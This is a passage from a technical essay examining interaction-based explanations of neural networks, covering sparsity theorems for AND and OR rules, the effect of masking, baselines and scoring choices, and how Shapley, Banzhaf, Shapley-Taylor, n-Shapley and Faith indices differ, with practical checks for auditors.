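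The limit on the net sums is the substantive assumption, but it can't produce sparsity by itself. We can take any network that meets all the assumptions with a cap of nine. At each order up to nine, we add a constant c to half of the dividends and subtract c from the other half, leaving one out where the number is odd. Every A(k) and every average ū(m) stays the same, so the assumptions still hold exactly, but the function now has about a thousand interactions of similar strength. The theorem still holds because η is now tiny and the bound is enormous. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is much higher when effects almost cancel, but point out that it stays well below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small.

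So the theorem needs a premise about cancellation, and whether real networks satisfy it has to be tested. The group's later work gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the interactions that language models did not share largely cancelled one another, and so did the ones that fine-tuning removed.

### The check on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, treating ten words from each sentence as the parts. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are small by current standards.

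| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs whose average score rises with visible parts | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions on those inputs | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions on the other inputs | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The actual counts are far below the bounds, and both are below 1,024. The inputs that break the second assumption are also fairly sparse, though less so, which again suggests that the theorem doesn't fully explain the sparsity.

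I don't read much into the bounds themselves. They allow 184 to 293 interactions to be salient, which is 18% to 29% of all possible ones. Since the threshold for salience was 5% of the strongest interaction's strength, these bounds only mean that the total strength of all interactions was on average about 9 to 15 times that of the strongest one.

The researchers discarded sentences where the model predicted a word like "the", and sentences where the full sentence's score was not far enough above the fully masked score. A large gap between the two scores makes a steady rise more likely, but an auditor may care most about the borderline decisions that this filter removes. The researchers also subtracted small "noise" terms from the scores, up to 4% of that gap, before computing the interactions.

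A sparse explanation can also be long. In the study of training, Ren and colleagues say the limit grows like n^ξ/τ, with ξ between about 1.9 and 2.2. When n rises from ten parts to a hundred, a limit of this form rises by a factor of roughly 80 to 160. The limit is then a tiny share of the 2^100 possible sets, but it could still leave thousands of rules to read.

### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues now use two criteria. The average score must rise with the number of visible parts, as before, and it must also rise smoothly: the gain from revealing one more part may change by at most C/n from one step to the next, where C is a constant. The bound on the number of salient interactions is

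U = M / (η · ε).

Here ε is both the error allowed in matching each score and the threshold for salience. M is the smallest total of the net AND and OR sums at each order that can reproduce the average scores to within ε. The coefficient η again compares net strength with total strength, this time over all orders together.

This result is cleaner and also covers OR rules. But for ten parts, the criteria still use only 11 averages to summarise 1,024 scores, so they detect cancellation no better than the old assumptions did. The group acknowledges that it does not derive the distribution of η. In its measurements, η averaged 0.376 for language models and exceeded 0.1 on more than 96.6% of inputs. For image networks, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 on more than 86.9%. At η = 0.1, the bound is ten times as large as it would be without cancellation.

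The values of M come partly from simulation. For each combination of n, C and ε, the researchers drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that met both criteria and reported the 95th percentile of M. They chose the range of C to match real networks, but the sequences don't come from networks, and one in twenty has a larger M than the reported figure. The criteria lead to sparsity when positive and negative effects also don't cancel too much, and the evidence for that condition is a measurement. "Two common criteria lead to sparsity" is therefore too strong a summary.

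### When interactions are not sparse

The 2023 paper describes cases where sparsity fails. One is random noise in the output, which builds up in the high-order dividends. Another is periodic functions, such as a score equal to the sine of the sum of the inputs. Sparsity also fails for large OR relations. For example, a network might recognise sky if any one of many patches is blue, and expressing this with AND rules alone takes a huge number of terms. The group proposes treating such a relation as one concept, as the OR rules of the newer model do.

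The most instructive failure is a small network that Ren and colleagues trained to judge parity, meaning whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, but p came out between 9.9 and 19.7. At p = 9.9, the network needs to keep only 0.1% of its score when half of the parts are visible, so the third assumption constrains almost nothing. If the score is 1 for an odd number of visible parts and 0 for an even number, the dividend at order k is (−2)^(k−1), which gives 1 for each single part, −2 for each pair, and −512 for all ten together. None of the 1,023 dividends is zero, so a network can be fully trained and accurate without having sparse interactions.

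Ren and colleagues reply that parity is not typical of classification, and for photographs or film reviews that seems right. But counting evidence is more typical. Suppose a majority-vote classifier outputs 1 when at least six of ten parts are visible, and 0 otherwise. Its dividends are 1, −6, 21, −56 and 126 for orders six to ten, and zero below that, so 386 interactions are non-zero. With the usual cut-off of 5% of the strongest, only 56 count as salient, which is within the range that the group reports for real networks. But those 56 interactions would be useless as an explanation, because they give a score of 0 when six or seven parts are visible and 21 when eight are, while the true score is 1 in each case.

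An abrupt vote like this violates the third assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. But the example shows why a count of salient interactions means little without a measure of fit. Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.997 for 100 interactions, which is better evidence of sparsity than the counts.

### AND, OR and parity as building blocks

Sparsity depends on the choice of building blocks, just as one third takes infinitely many digits to write in base ten but only one in base three.

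The main alternative to AND rules is the Fourier basis, whose terms are parities. A parity term adds its weight to the score if an even number of its parts are masked, and subtracts it if the number is odd. Kang and colleagues base their search method on these terms. The table below shows the number of terms for functions of ten parts, with the constant included in the Fourier column.

| Function of all ten parts | AND rules only | OR rules only | Fourier terms |
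|---|---|---|---|
| AND: are all visible? | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| OR: is any visible? | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity: is an odd number visible? | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

Each function is about as simple as possible in one column and about as complicated as possible in the others. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) points out more generally that different transforms offer different notions of sparsity, which suit, for instance, goods that complement or substitute for each other. The claim that a network is sparse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the terms in which the network is sparse, such as AND and OR rules.

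One group found networks sparse in AND and OR rules, and another found them sparse in parities. Both findings can hold, probably because most of the interactions that matter are small. An AND of two parts needs only four parity (Fourier) terms, and an AND of three needs eight. The highest order is also the same in every column, since each basis is a different way of writing the same polynomial. So it is close to a fact about the network that the score depends mostly on small groups of parts, but the claim that it depends on 40 particular AND rules partly reflects the choice of notation.

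"Mostly" needs care because rewriting parities as ANDs magnifies the high-order terms. A parity term on k parts becomes an AND term 2^k times as large, plus terms for all the subsets. For example, a parity of six parts with a weight of 0.01 yields a six-part AND with a weight of 0.64. Erginbas and colleagues attribute the difficulty to overlap. The rule for a set and the rule for a larger set containing it often apply together, so AND functions, unlike parities, are not orthogonal. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search method based on AND terms failed in practice because this overlap amplified noise. These criticisms concern the use of ANDs for estimation, and AND rules are probably still easier for people to read.

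Allowing both AND and OR rules makes short descriptions easier to find, but the descriptions are no longer unique, as the "never fails" example showed. Chen and colleagues found that their version of the fitting procedure produced sparser interactions than plain dividends, even after they doubled the list of dividends to make the comparison fair. This confirms that some of the sparsity comes from the fitting.

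Zhang and colleagues also computed the R² of 0.997 on the same masked versions they used to fit the weights. It measures how well 100 rules compress the scores, not whether rules fitted to some of the masked versions would predict the others. Kang and colleagues do test prediction, using 10,000 random test masks per input.

### Why transformers may favour low orders

If low order is the part of the claim that still holds after a change of basis, an explanation of it from outside the theory of interactions would help. One exists for transformers, the design behind current language models, and it starts from sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at an input is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped alone. Its average over all inputs equals the average order of the function's parity terms, weighted by their squared (and suitably scaled) coefficients. This average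 is 10 for the parity of ten bits and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that highly sensitive transformers are brittle. Some settings of the weights compute parity, but on long inputs, a tiny random change to those weights usually produces a much less sensitive function. Training makes many small changes to the weights, so it is unlikely to find such an isolated setting.

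*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs at which it is insensitive to single-bit flips. Functions with no such inputs, such as parity, occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. In the paper's experiments, the sensitivities of random transformers were heavily skewed towards zero and remained so after training.

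I think this finding is compatible with the medium-order interactions that the Shanghai group found in untrained networks. An untrained network's output may barely change when its input changes, and that small change can still look like noise after a researcher rescales it.

Researchers disagree about what causes sparsity. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the task and explicitly not to the network's architecture. But Hahn and Rofin note that older recurrent networks learn parity easily and transformers don't. The task is the same, so the architecture must matter for at least some functions. Part of what looks like learned logic in a language model may therefore be a built-in preference for simple functions, which would also make different transformers resemble one another.

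These theorems have limits. They describe bit strings as their length grows, not ten masked words in a sentence. For long enough inputs, Kövér and colleagues' theorem groups the function that copies the first bit with those that are hard to learn, although transformers learn it well in practice. Average sensitivity also may not be the best measure of simplicity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that it has notable drawbacks and proposes noise stability, which measures the effect of random changes to many inputs at once. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee few AND rules, since Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn majority votes, the function that needed 386 of them. Hahn and Rofin's brittleness disappears when the model can write down intermediate steps, as today's reasoning models do at length.

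### Same scores, same interactions

Suppose two networks decide on loans. One has memorised a list of postcodes and marks down applicants whose postcode is on it. The other infers each applicant's ethnic group from the postcode and marks down one group. If both give the same score to every masked version of an application, their interactions are identical, because interactions are computed only from those scores. An auditor could not use the interactions to tell the two methods apart, even though the difference would matter a great deal to the audit.

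The group has made this point about other methods. In the study of training, Ren and colleagues write that a close match between a network's output and a simpler stand-in can't guarantee that both use the same patterns of inference. They also say that the network has no explicit neuron for an AND relation. Their case for treating interactions differently rests on sparsity, matching and transfer. But matching is a mathematical identity, and sparsity is a property of the scores in a chosen basis, so neither describes the network's internal computation.

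The remaining argument is transfer, the group's main reply to Li and Zhang's worry that the decomposition is only arithmetic. Salient interactions recur across inputs and networks, which is good evidence that the scores contain regularities that the interactions capture. It isn't evidence for AND and OR rules in particular. If two networks give nearly the same scores on all masked versions of an input, their Fourier terms and Shapley values will also be nearly the same. The two loan networks would pass a transfer test perfectly.

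The theorem limits the number of interactions on each input separately, so a network could satisfy it while using a different set of 30 interactions on every input. A network that had memorised its training data might do something like that. Ren and colleagues also argue that transfer across inputs follows from sparsity, since otherwise the total number of patterns in a network would be explosively large, but the theorem doesn't limit that total.

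Zhang and colleagues conceded in 2026 that AND and OR rules are not the network's full function, and described their method as projecting the network's inference patterns onto the space of interactions. They still suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons because interactions, unlike neurons, transfer between models. This is weak support, since any summary of the scores will transfer between networks that behave alike. "Projection" is the better description, because the AND-OR model reproduces the scores almost exactly for one input, one division into parts and one choice of baseline values, but leaves out the network's behaviour on every other input and the computation that produced the scores.

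## How much does the result depend on masking and on the choice of inputs?

Before computing any interaction, a researcher has to decide which parts of the input to study, how to hide them and which output to score. Each choice can change an interaction's size or sign, or make it disappear, while the interaction weights still add up exactly to the scores.

### Which parts count as inputs

Dividing a prompt into ten parts already requires 1,024 runs of the network, so researchers rarely divide up the whole prompt. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of legal language models from Quanshi Zhang's group, is typical. Legal experts picked ten informative phrases from each case, and the rest of the text stayed visible throughout. The computation took 4 to 15 minutes per input on one A100 processor, for a model with 14 billion weights. The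 researchers also made sure that hiding all ten phrases would substantially change the verdict. This guarantees that there is something to explain but leaves out cases where the verdict depends mostly on the remaining text.

Keeping a part visible doesn't remove its interactions. It folds them into the effects of the parts under study. The dividend that the researcher then measures for a set S is

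I′(S) = Σ I(S ∪ B), summed over every set B of background parts, including the empty set.

Merging two parts into one has a similar effect, because the merged part's effect includes both single effects and the interaction between them. The plain dividends of "never fails" show how much this can matter. All three rows below are calculated from the same four scores.

| Division of the phrase | Effects |
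|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" are separate parts | "never" −1, "fails" −1, both +3 |
| "never" is a part, "fails" is always visible | "never" +2 |
| "never fails" is a single part | "never fails" +1 |

The word "never" counts against the film in one analysis and in its favour in another, and the last analysis contains no interaction. The order of an interaction therefore depends on the background. When someone studies ten words from a long prompt, an apparent interaction between two of them may also depend on any number of words that were never hidden.

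Zhang and colleagues divide a photograph into 25 blocks and always leave visible the 15 where the network is least active. If an X-ray were treated the same way and a hospital's tag sat in one of those 15 blocks, the tag would be visible in every masked version, so no interaction would include it. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore mask the parts that could be bad reasons for a decision, even if the network's activity there is low.

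The same researchers counted salient interactions on one division of the photographs but checked the conditions of their sparsity theorem on another. For the check, they joined neighbouring blocks into 13 parts that covered the whole grid, because 25 separate blocks would have needed 33 million runs per image.

Grouping can also bias a comparison between text and images. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a vision-language model relies on the wording of a question about a picture instead of the picture itself. The paper combines neighbouring image patches into larger parts so that image parts don't vastly outnumber the words. But its measure uses the average Shapley value per text part and per image part, so halving the number of image parts would roughly double the image's average, even if the model behaved identically.

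### Where to mask and what to score

Interaction analysis needs only queries in principle, but many implementations need access to the network's internals. For text, Zhang and colleagues replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. For photographs, they overwrite features in an early layer. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can do neither. Overwriting features can also leave traces of a hidden block of the image, because features in that layer already combine neighbouring pixels, and those along the block's border stay visible.

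The result depends just as much on how the output is scored. Zhang and colleagues score one next word, while the legal study adds up the log odds of every token in the verdict. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues score how close the model's answer comes to the one it gives from text alone, so a positive value in their analysis means a pull towards the text-only answer, whether or not that answer is right.

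The scale used to measure the output can by itself create an interaction. Suppose the log odds of an answer start at zero, and each of two clues adds 2 whether or not the other is present. The probability of the answer is 0.50 with neither clue, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. On the probability scale, the pair has an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. An auditor would be wrong to read this as evidence that the network combines the clues, because the interaction comes only from the choice of scale.

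### Baselines trained to make interactions sparse

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose choosing the baseline that gives the simplest explanation. They argue that a wrong baseline splits one interaction into several. Their example is the function (p − 2)(q − 3), which equals 1 at p = 3 and q = 4.

| Baseline | Constant | p alone | q alone | p and q | Shapley values of p and q |
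|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, q = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −1 and 0 |

For products like this one, they prove that m wrong baseline values can turn a single interaction into as many as 2^m. Their method searches for the baseline values that leave the fewest salient interactions. Counting every interaction would take too long, so in practice they penalise low-order effects during training, reasoning that a wrong baseline tends to break a high-order interaction into low-order pieces. That penalty is hard to reconcile with the group's later finding that low-order interactions are the most likely to generalise.

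Both rows of the table are right, but they compare the input with different baselines, so calling one baseline "correct" also goes too far. If p = 1 and q = 1 describe a typical loan applicant, an auditor may want that comparison, even though it takes more terms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline or when they present the result as the one true attribution.

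Ren and colleagues tested several baselines on 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. They masked random parts of each image and measured what fraction of the original interaction strength remained, after subtracting the amount found in white noise. This fraction should be small for a good baseline.

| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
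| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values sampled to fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline did best, but it was trained to do something close to what was measured. More surprisingly, zero did worst on digits and the average did worst on photographs. Li and Zhang used zero for digits and the average for photographs in their 2023 tests of whether interactions recur.

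The choice of baseline can also change what an auditor concludes about discrimination. On census data, occupation appeared to influence income predictions more than marital status did when the baselines were learned, but marital status appeared important in one of the examples with SHAP's baselines. Ren and colleagues considered their result more reliable partly because it roughly matched life experience. An auditor can't use that standard, because a model may rely on marital status where it shouldn't.

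The legal study adopted this method and trained its baseline embeddings "to extract the sparsest interactions", then minimised the total strength of the AND and OR weights during fitting. Both steps favoured sparsity before anyone counted the interactions. A single embedding usually has thousands of adjustable numbers, more than the 1,024 scores of one input. The network limits how those numbers can change the scores, so the procedure probably doesn't create all of the sparsity. It would be fairer to train the baseline on some inputs and count interactions on others, then repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network.

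### Masked inputs the network never saw in training

A photograph with grey squares, or a sentence with five placeholders, may be unlike anything in a network's training data, so the network's output may depend on the mask instead of on what remains visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes convolutional image networks that misclassified a picture after the researchers hid a small part of it, no matter which part. As a result, LIME, a method that fits a simple model to masked versions, gave inconsistent explanations that were indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which hiding unimportant regions pushes predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. It proposes a correction for this shift.

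A network's reaction to the mask can look like an interaction between parts of the input. If masking lowers the score by an amount that grows with the square of the number of hidden parts, every pair of parts gets the same interaction, even though the network doesn't rely on any pair to make its decision.

Language models vary in how well they handle masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that diffusion language models learn by filling in masked tokens, so they learn to treat a mask as "no information". Autoregressive models, which write one token after another, don't learn such a mask, and padding tokens or zeros are unlike the inputs they were trained on.

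Deleting a word instead of replacing it with a placeholder shifts the positions of later words and can change how the model splits the text into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), like Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, avoids these problems by blocking the model's attention to the hidden tokens, but this again requires access to the model's internals.

Replacing the hidden parts of an input with values sampled from real data makes each part plausible, but not always the combination. Sampling values that fit the visible parts avoids implausible combinations, but the necessary distribution is hard to estimate, and a part the model ignores can seem influential because it is related to one the model uses. For example, a loan model might use only the postcode. If the auditor hides the postcode and samples a replacement that fits the applicant's ethnic group, ethnic group will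 seem to influence the score. The auditor might want to know about that association, but it isn't evidence that the model uses ethnic group directly.

Using a paraphrase or a substitute word keeps the text natural, but it doesn't show the effect of only removing the original wording. Replacing "never" with "rarely", for example, measures the difference between the two words. That difference is often closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it takes several substitutes to separate the effect of removing "never" from the effect of adding "rarely".

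For images, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the existing baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the removed regions with a generative model didn't solve the problem. With most of the baselines they checked, the network still classified the image with high confidence when it contained nothing but the baseline. This affects interactions because the dividend of every single part is calculated by subtracting v(nothing), which is supposed to be neutral.

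### How much explanations change with the baseline

Picard and colleagues also measured how the baseline affects a common test of explanations. The deletion test replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with the baseline and records how fast the network's score falls. On more than 2,000 photographs, the ranking of over 15 explanation methods depended heavily on the baseline. They prove that even for a linear model, a zero baseline and random noise favour different methods. The reverse test, which adds pixels to an empty image, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution.

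*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how the choice of baseline affects Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. On 500 photographs, the method's score on a test of how well it ranks pixels was 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average one and 0.304 with a blurred one. Scores for the paper's own variant differed much less, ranging from 0.314 to 0.345. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work in which zero and average baselines gave most features attributions of opposite sign for the same model and input.

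There is less evidence about interactions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) tested how well an approximation recovers exact values on small molecular graphs, using 30 graphs for each of three baselines. The cosine similarity between approximate and exact Shapley values was at least 0.976 for all three baselines. For pairwise interactions, it was about 0.87 when masked values were replaced with the average or zero, and 0.72 when they were replaced with one. Each comparison used the same baseline for the approximate and exact values, so the test shows that pairwise interactions are harder to estimate, but it doesn't show whether their values agree across baselines.

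By contrast, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) tried removing words, blocking attention and substituting tokens in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The score for recognising interactions changed by at most 0.05 in every setting. The choice of baseline may therefore matter little for some models and some summary scores, but an auditor needs to measure its effect for the model and finding at hand.

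### Fifty models and five prompt layouts

Zhang and colleagues' R² of 0.997 covers only predictions for masked inputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing natural edits in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They gave 50 open language models, with up to 72 billion weights, multiple-choice questions in five layouts that differed only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". They treated the words of the question and the options as the parts to mask, left the layout visible, and used the log odds of the correct answer as the output score.

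When a new layout changed a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled in strength or fell to less than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed similar. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

One question asked which animal does NOT lay eggs. When the layout changed, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. An auditor who had seen only the first layout might have cited the four-word interaction as proof that the model understood the question.

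Qin and colleagues measure the instability by averaging |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|)/2) over the interactions that are salient in either layout. This ratio is 0 when an interaction is the same in both layouts and 2 when its sign changes. The averages for the 50 models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. For a single interaction, a ratio of 1.27 means that its strength changed by a factor of about 4.5.

Larger models, instruction-tuned models, and models given worked examples in the prompt were generally more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, were generally less stable. Low-order interactions were the most stable and improved the most. These patterns also held for open-ended tasks with paraphrased or reordered instructions.

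It isn't clear how much of the instability comes from the models. Chen and colleagues found that two fits to the same scores could produce quite different lists, and the new measure doesn't separate that effect from a real response to the layout. Fitting each layout twice would show how much change the procedure alone produces. High-order dividends also add up more scores, which magnifies small changes. And a model may be more sensitive to layout when half of the question is missing than when the whole question is present.

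The masks also complicate comparisons between models. Qin and colleagues used an unknown-word token where one was available and a padding token otherwise. In many of the Qwen and OLMo models, that padding token also marks the end of a text. They say this kind of replacement avoids unfamiliar inputs, which is hard to accept when several end-of-text markers interrupt a question. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B had different masks, so the tuned model's better score (1.37 against 1.58) may not come entirely from tuning.

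### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor should first record the parts, the background, the baseline and the output score, because an interaction has no definite value without them. The auditor should then repeat the fit on the same scores with different starting values. Interactions that change between those runs are too uncertain to interpret, whatever the baseline.

The auditor can then repeat the analysis with at least two other kinds of masking, such as a different placeholder and sampled words, and with a few prompt layouts that should not affect the answer. An interaction that keeps its sign and approximate size is a much better candidate for a real reason. If the auditor merges "never" and "fails" into one part and keeps the same masks, the merged effect must be −1 − 1 + 3 = +1, so agreement on that sum is not further evidence. The auditor can learn more by moving background words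 into the list of parts and checking whether an apparent single-word effect depends on them.

The last check is to edit the text. An auditor can't determine the effect of a substitute word from the masked scores, because the substitute appears in none of the masked versions. In the legal study, changing a robbery victim from a judge to a volunteer changed the verdict, and the researchers had to recompute the interactions for the new wording.

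For "Her acting never fails to impress", the masked scores imply that removing "never" will lower the score from +1 to −1. The auditor should write that prediction down, then try "Her acting fails to impress" and "Her acting often fails to impress". As a control, the auditor should also make edits of similar size elsewhere in the review. If the score falls under the placeholder but not under the natural edits, the interaction mostly describes how the model reacts to placeholders. Each edit takes one query, while another full analysis of ten parts takes 1,024, so an auditor can test every interaction that the final report will rely on.

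## How do the interaction indices differ?

After fixing the parts, the baseline and the output score, an auditor still has to choose an interaction index, and that choice can determine whether two parts seem to interact at all. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) described how best to extend the Shapley value to interactions as an open research question, with three competing definitions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can compute up to ten indices.

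Most of these indices are weighted sums of Harsanyi dividends. They differ mainly in how much weight a large set's dividend gets in the score of a smaller set.

Suppose a hospital's triage model outputs 1 ("urgent") if a patient's record shows fever, rash and a stiff neck, and 0 otherwise. Masking a symptom makes it count as absent. The dividend is 1 for the three symptoms together and 0 for each symptom alone and for each pair.

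### Averaging over what else is visible

The dividend of fever and rash is their joint effect when everything else is masked, which is zero here. If the stiff neck is visible, though, fever and rash have a joint effect of 1, because neither makes the case urgent without the other. To calculate the joint effect of a set S when another set T is already visible, we apply the dividend formula with T left visible throughout:

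Δ(S | T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over every set L contained in S.

The Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index both average this quantity over the possible sets T. Suppose each part outside S is visible with probability x. The dividend of a larger set T that contains S then counts only if all of T's other parts are visible, which has probability x^(t − s), where s and t are the sizes of S and T. The Shapley interaction index gives every x from 0 to 1 equal weight, and the Banzhaf interaction index sets x to one half. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give both averages as integrals, which work out to

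Shapley interaction: SI(S) = Σ I(T) / (t − s + 1)

Banzhaf interaction: BI(S) = Σ I(T) / 2^(t − s)

summed over every set T that contains S, including S itself. For a single part, SI is the ordinary Shapley value. BI is the Banzhaf value, which averages a part's effect over all sets of other parts instead of over all orders.

In the triage example, SI gives 1/3 to each symptom, 1/2 to each pair and 1 to all three. These scores add up to 3.5, although the model's output never exceeds 1. BI gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 3.25. The 1/2 for fever and rash is a correct average, since their joint effect is 0 without the stiff neck and 1 with it. But an auditor can't add these scores to get the output. For "never fails", SI gives +0.5 to each word and +3 to the pair, which add up to +4, but the model's score is +1.

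### Indices with a cap

Ten parts form 1,023 non-empty sets, but only 55 contain one or two parts. To keep the list short, many researchers score only sets of up to k parts. The index must then either drop the dividends of larger sets or spread them over smaller ones.

**Shapley-Taylor.** Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave every set below the cap with its own dividend. They divide each larger dividend equally among its subsets of exactly k parts:

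ST(S) = I(S) if s < k

ST(S) = Σ I(T) / C(t, k) if s = k, summed over every T that contains S.

With a cap of two, each symptom gets 0. The dividend of 1 goes to the three pairs, which get 1/3 each.

**n-Shapley values.** Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start from the Shapley interaction scores and correct the lower orders until everything adds up to the output:

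nS(S) = Σ B(j) · SI(S ∪ K), summed over every set K of j parts outside S, for j from 0 to k − s.

The B(j) are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6. In terms of dividends, nS(S) is I(S) plus a multiple of I(T) for every T that contains S and exceeds the cap. That multiple is Σ C(t − s, j) · B(j) / (t − s − j + 1), again for j from 0 to k − s. Each pair gets 1/2, and fever gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of its two pairs' scores, which is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The formula in the appendix of Bordt and von Luxburg gives the same value for fever. A coefficient in their main text would give 1/12, but this looks like a misprint, because the scores would then not add up to 1.

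**Faith-Shap.** Tsai and colleagues treat the problem as curve fitting. They choose scores for all sets up to the cap so that, on each masked version, the scores of the sets that are fully visible add up as closely as possible to v. The fit must be exact when nothing or everything is visible. Every other version gets a weight proportional to 1 / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), where s is now the number of visible parts. With ten parts, a version with one visible part weighs 70 times as much as a version with five. The solution is

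FS(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k − s) · s/(k + s) · C(k, s) · Σ I(T) · C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s),

summed over every T that contains S and has more than k parts. It gives −1/6 to each symptom and 1/2 to each pair.

**Faith-Banzhaf.** This index fits the scores in the same way but weights all masked versions equally and requires no exact matches:

FB(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k − s) · Σ I(T) · C(t − s − 1, k − s) / 2^(t − s),

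summed over the same sets T. It gives −1/4 to each symptom, 1/2 to each pair, and a constant of 1/8 that applies even when nothing is visible.

| Index | Constant | Each symptom | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | – | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | – | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor, cap 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
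| n-Shapley, cap 2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, cap 2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, cap 2 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | – | 7/8 |

n-Shapley and Faith-Shap agree here only because the rule has three parts. If the model required a fourth symptom, Faith-Shap would give −1/5 to each symptom and 3/10 to each pair, while n-Shapley would give −1/4 and 1/3.

### The axioms

Researchers usually defend an index by listing properties, or axioms, that it satisfies. All six indices share three of these.

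- *Linearity*: if a model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, its interactions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: two parts that have the same effect in every context get the same scores.
- *Dummy*: a part that never changes the score gets zero, and so does every set that includes it.

The dummy axiom lets an auditor confirm that a model's output depends on an input. If an exact calculation gives a loan applicant's ethnic group a non-zero score, alone or in any set, then masking it must change the output in at least one masked version of the application. A zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores it because, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out, an input can be involved in several interactions whose effects cancel.

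The indices disagree about the other properties.

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(everything) − v(nothing).
- *Recursion*: the score of a pair equals one part's score when the other is always present, minus its score when the other is always absent. Larger sets follow the same pattern.
- *Interaction distribution*: if the model is a single AND rule, no set below the cap gets a share of it, except the rule's own set.
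- *Faithfulness*: the scores are the best fit to v under some weighting of the masked versions.
- *2-efficiency*: if someone merges two parts into one, the merged part's score equals the sum of their separate scores.

The last property matters when a developer chooses how to store the data. If the hospital merged fever and rash into one column, that column's Banzhaf value would be 1/2, the sum of the two separate columns' values of 1/4 each. Its Shapley value would also be 1/2, but the separate columns' Shapley values add up to 2/3, so merging them would reduce their apparent influence without changing the model's decisions.

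| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Faithfulness | 2-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| n-Shapley | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
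| Faith-Banzhaf | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The entries follow Tsai and colleagues, except for n-Shapley, which they don't include. That row follows from its definition and from the triage example.

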